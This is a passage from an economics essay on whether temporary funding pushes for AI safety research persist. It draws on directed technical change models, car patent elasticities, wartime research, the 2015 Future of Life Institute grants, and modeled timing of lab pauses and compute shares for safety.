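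The spillover estimate is imprecise, however. Moving it two standard errors either way, while holding the firm's own elasticity fixed, gives a half-life between 5.6 and 12 years. The half-life also depends on how much labs publish. A test for deceptive behaviour can't help other labs if one company keeps it private, so a grant that requires publication could lead to about three times as many further papers as one that doesn't.

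### When a temporary push becomes permanent

In these formulas, a push becomes permanent only if the elasticity, including any spillovers, reaches 1. Growth in the field doesn't change that condition. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage effect of a large push lasts no longer than that of a small one.

By contrast, in the model of clean and dirty energy described at the start, from *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), a large enough push changes the direction of research permanently. If the push is too small, research eventually ends up where it would have been without it. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between clean and dirty energy, which measures how readily users replace one with the other when their relative price changes. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is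 below 1.

Scientists in the model compare the profit from a clean invention with the profit from a dirty one. If the two fields are equally easy to make progress in, and leaving aside the progress made in the current year, the comparison comes down to:

clean profit / dirty profit = (clean technology level / dirty technology level)^[(1 − α)(s − 1)]

Here s is the elasticity of substitution and α is the share of machines in production costs, which is one-third in the model. Suppose s is 3 and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. A clean invention then earns about 40 percent as much as a dirty one, so scientists choose dirty research and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies the profits from clean research by a little more than 2.5 makes them choose clean research instead. Clean technology then catches up, and once it is ahead, scientists prefer it without a subsidy.

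If s is 10, the subsidy has to multiply profits by about 64. Closer substitutes therefore make the change harder to start, but it still lasts once clean technology is ahead.

A temporary subsidy can change research permanently without solving the problem that motivated the subsidy. When s is between 1 and 1.5, it can move research to clean technology for good, but the use of dirty energy keeps growing along with the economy, so preventing an environmental disaster takes a permanent policy. If the two kinds of energy are complements, even a permanent policy prevents disaster only by stopping long-run growth.

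Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change: Comment*, consider the elasticities of substitution used in the simulations (3 and 10) unrealistic and argue that more plausible values lead to very different results. The model also lets scientists switch fields freely, whereas the evidence on clean inventors and on NIH applicants suggests that few do. When switching is difficult, a change in research direction is harder both to start and to undo.

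If the effects of funding fade gradually, ten small grants do about as much as one grant of the same total size. If there is a threshold, a grant that falls just short of it has little long-run effect, and funders would do better to pool their money or extend a push until safety work can sustain itself. The car data don't show a threshold, but the regressions assume a constant elasticity, so they aren't designed to find one.

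### Whether safety and capability are substitutes

Aghion and colleagues assume in their theoretical model that drivers substitute between petrol and electric cars more readily than between cars and everything else. They show that a firm's advantage in one technology leads it to do more research of the same kind only if this substitution is strong enough. It isn't obvious that safety and capability meet that condition. Customers don't buy a safe but useless AI model instead of a capable one, so safety and capability may be complements, like brakes and engines.

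Safety and capabilities research are plausibly complements. As models become more capable, mistakes and misuse do more harm, so further safety work is more valuable. A developer may also be unable to sell a capable model until it is safe enough. Gan notes that Anthropic reports in its filing to sell shares that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities.

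The opposite view is that customers will often accept more capability in place of more safety. A business that wants to automate its bookkeeping may choose the model that makes fewer errors, even if another is less likely to help someone attack a power grid. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who aren't its customers. Safety and capability could then be substitutes in the market, which labs respond to, even if they are complements for society.

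How long an early funding push lasts depends on how progress in one field changes the reward for work in the other. Knowing that the fields compete for researchers and chips isn't enough to predict this. In the 2012 model, clean and dirty research always compete for the same scientists, whether the two kinds of energy are substitutes or complements.

If safety and capability research are complements, the lock-in argument reverses. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an invention in a field that is half as advanced as the other earns about 26 percent more than one in the leading field. Scientists move to whichever field is behind, so a head start in capability eventually draws people into safety. But a push for safety also weakens the reward for the next safety project. If this made the stock elasticity −0.3, each extra safety paper would displace about 0.23 later ones.

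A grant could still be valuable in that case, because it would make the safety work available sooner. It could also bring forward the release of a more capable model, if unfinished safety work was delaying it. Whether the grant reduced danger would then depend on how much safer the model was and how much sooner people used it.

If safety and capability research are substitutes, a successful push lasts longer, but so does capability's lead. Waiting for labs to correct the balance themselves would then be a mistake, because the reward for safety work would keep falling behind the reward for capability work. The case for a large early push is therefore strongest if the two are substitutes and safety is not yet too far behind.

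Safety and capability may be complements in some kinds of work and substitutes in others. A filter that lets a company sell its model to hospitals raises the value of capability, while a rule that limits what a model may do without supervision could lower it. Researchers could test this by following labs after an unexpectedly large advance in capability. If safety and capability are complements, the labs that made the advance should start more safety projects than other labs, even without outside money. New regulation at the same time would spoil the comparison, since it could produce the same increase.

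Some safety work also advances capability directly, apart from how the two combine in a product. Gan tests how much this matters for a regulator who must fix the division of computing power before learning how safety research works. In one version of the model, the regulator's rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best rule of the same kind if safety work doesn't advance capability, but up to 5.9 points higher if it might. A given rule has smaller drawbacks when safety work speeds up capability, so a regulator who knew that it did could assign more computing power to safety. The model doesn't estimate how common it is for safety work to advance capability.

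### Wartime research and the 2015 safety grants

The American government's research effort in the Second World War is the best-known large funding push that ended. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other military needs, and closed in 1947. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) find that local technology clusters that received more of this money produced more patents than those that received less, until at least the 1970s. They also find that American invention as a whole shifted toward the technologies the office had supported.

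This is much longer than the car estimates suggest. With the elasticity of 0.574 for an industry-wide push, only about 11 percent of the effect on the stock would remain after 25 years. Gross and Sampat say the effect persists because firms and inventors tend to gather where others already work, which could make feedback stronger in a place than in a single firm.

But the Cold War brought more money for military research, much of it in electronics, and some of it went to places that had done well during the war. A cluster that still led in 1970 may have owed this partly to later contracts. Those contracts are an effect of the first push if the government chose the cluster for skills it had gained in the war, but a separate cause if the government would have chosen it anyway.

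The size of the wartime research effort also limits the comparison with safety grants. It was one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history, and it brought whole groups of scientists together to work on one problem. If funding has to reach some threshold to have a lasting effect, the wartime effort could have reached it even if a few small grants would not.

A closer case is the set of grants that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, announced in July 2015. It had received $10 million from Elon Musk in January, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and gave them about $7 million. Most of the projects started that autumn and could run for up to three years.

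Some recipients stayed in the field. Stuart Russell, who was funded to work on aligning AI systems with human values, opened a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. Owain Evans, who studied how machines could infer people's values, still does safety research. Others went on to other work, including Manuela Veloso, whose project aimed to get AI systems to explain themselves. She left for JPMorgan in 2018 to lead its AI research.

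These careers provide little evidence about feedback. Russell had written about the dangers of advanced AI before he applied for the 2015 grant, so he might have continued without it. His centre later opened with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which makes it hard to tell what effect the earlier grant had. Evans may also have had a lasting interest in the subject, which would explain both his application and his later work.

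Acknowledgements in papers don't help much either. Of the safety papers at the three main conferences from 2019 to 2026, 8 list the Future of Life Institute as a funder and 120 list Open Philanthropy. Most of the work from the 2015 grants would have come out before 2019, and later grants may have funded some of the eight papers. A researcher whose first safety project led to ten more would also have no reason to thank the original funder in the last of them.

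Even if the effect were large at first, it would become too small relative to the field to distinguish from ordinary variation in total paper counts. Suppose the grants had made the safety stock 20 percent larger in 2018, the field then doubled every year, and the elasticity was 0.3. By 2026 the stock would be only about a quarter of 1 percent larger than without the grants, although the number of extra papers would have roughly tripled.

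As with the Future Fund, comparing the winners with narrowly rejected applicants would be more useful. No such comparison seems to have been published, and with 37 winners, only a big difference would stand out.

### Spending early or late

A funder who wants the largest possible safety stock at some future date can spend now, or invest the money and spend it later. If papers always cost the same and the investment earns r a year, spending now is better when:

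1 − d + (g + d)e > 1 + r

With e at 0.3, the left side is 1.16 in a field that doubles every year. The extra stock from an early grant then grows by 16 percent a year, which beats an investment that earns 5 percent. In a steady field the left side is 0.86, so waiting is better. Without feedback, waiting is always better by this measure, because the stock from an early grant only shrinks.

But this counts only the stock of safety knowledge on the final day. Safety knowledge can also prevent accidents before then, which is a reason to spend early even without feedback.

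In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines this reason by modeling a lab over 18 months, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. Without any slowdown, the lab has a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent. The lab can pause capability research once, for twelve months, and use the freed computing power for safety.

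A short pause is worthwhile if it reduces later danger by more than the danger of running the current model during the pause. At the start, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all of the danger lies ahead, so a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, even with safety research at its usual level. From about month 16, a one-month pause would raise that chance, because the current model has become dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

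The best time for the full twelve-month pause depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve and on how much early knowledge still applies to later models.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, immediate pause | Chance of catastrophe, best pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
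| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models to study helps noticeably only in the last row, where it gains just three percentage points. For comparison, the car study's depreciation rate of 20 percent a year would leave about 72 percent of the knowledge after 18 months. Safety methods could lose their value much faster if they stop working on stronger models.

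A legal limit on the monthly rate of catastrophe can change the best date to start a pause. In the last row's case, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the rate within a limit of 0.15. Knowledge from an earlier pause would have lost too much of its value by the end, and a later pause would start after the lab had broken the limit.

Early safety work also does better in Gan's other model, which divides computing power between safety, capability and customers. Giving safety a constant share of about 15 percent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. The best schedule Gan found with the same loss to customers lowers the chance to 51 percent. It gives safety more than a third of computing power at the start and returns to the usual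 5 percent halfway through the advance in capability. Customers lose less when the lab diverts computing power from them at the start, because computing power is scarcer and models are weaker then.

This result can also reverse. Safety's share would grow relative to customers' share only if the productivity of safety research rose by more than 5.5 percent a month, and even that might not be enough. The model also gives customer services the same weight at every date, but in economic models where people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, spending on safety tends to rise over time.

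The two models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have the same author and use nearly the same equations and assumptions. Their percentages are calculated from one scenario rather than measured. The percentages also apply to months within a short and dangerous period, so they don't show whether a dollar in 2015 was worth more than a dollar in 2026.

Neither model includes feedback, because the regulator decides how much safety research the lab does and past safety work doesn't affect that decision. Early work has an advantage only because more danger is left to reduce, so the advantage would exist even in a lab whose output depended entirely on a lasting preference. Feedback would increase the advantage, provided the extra work it produced also came in time.

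In both models, a lab can also move a third or more of its computing power to safety immediately and use it well. A real lab would need people who know the subject and tests that are ready to run, unless AI agents could supply the expertise and the tests. Grants made years earlier could therefore matter even if most of the papers they funded were out of date by then, because the people and tests they funded could let the lab start useful work in the first month instead of spending the pause on recruitment.
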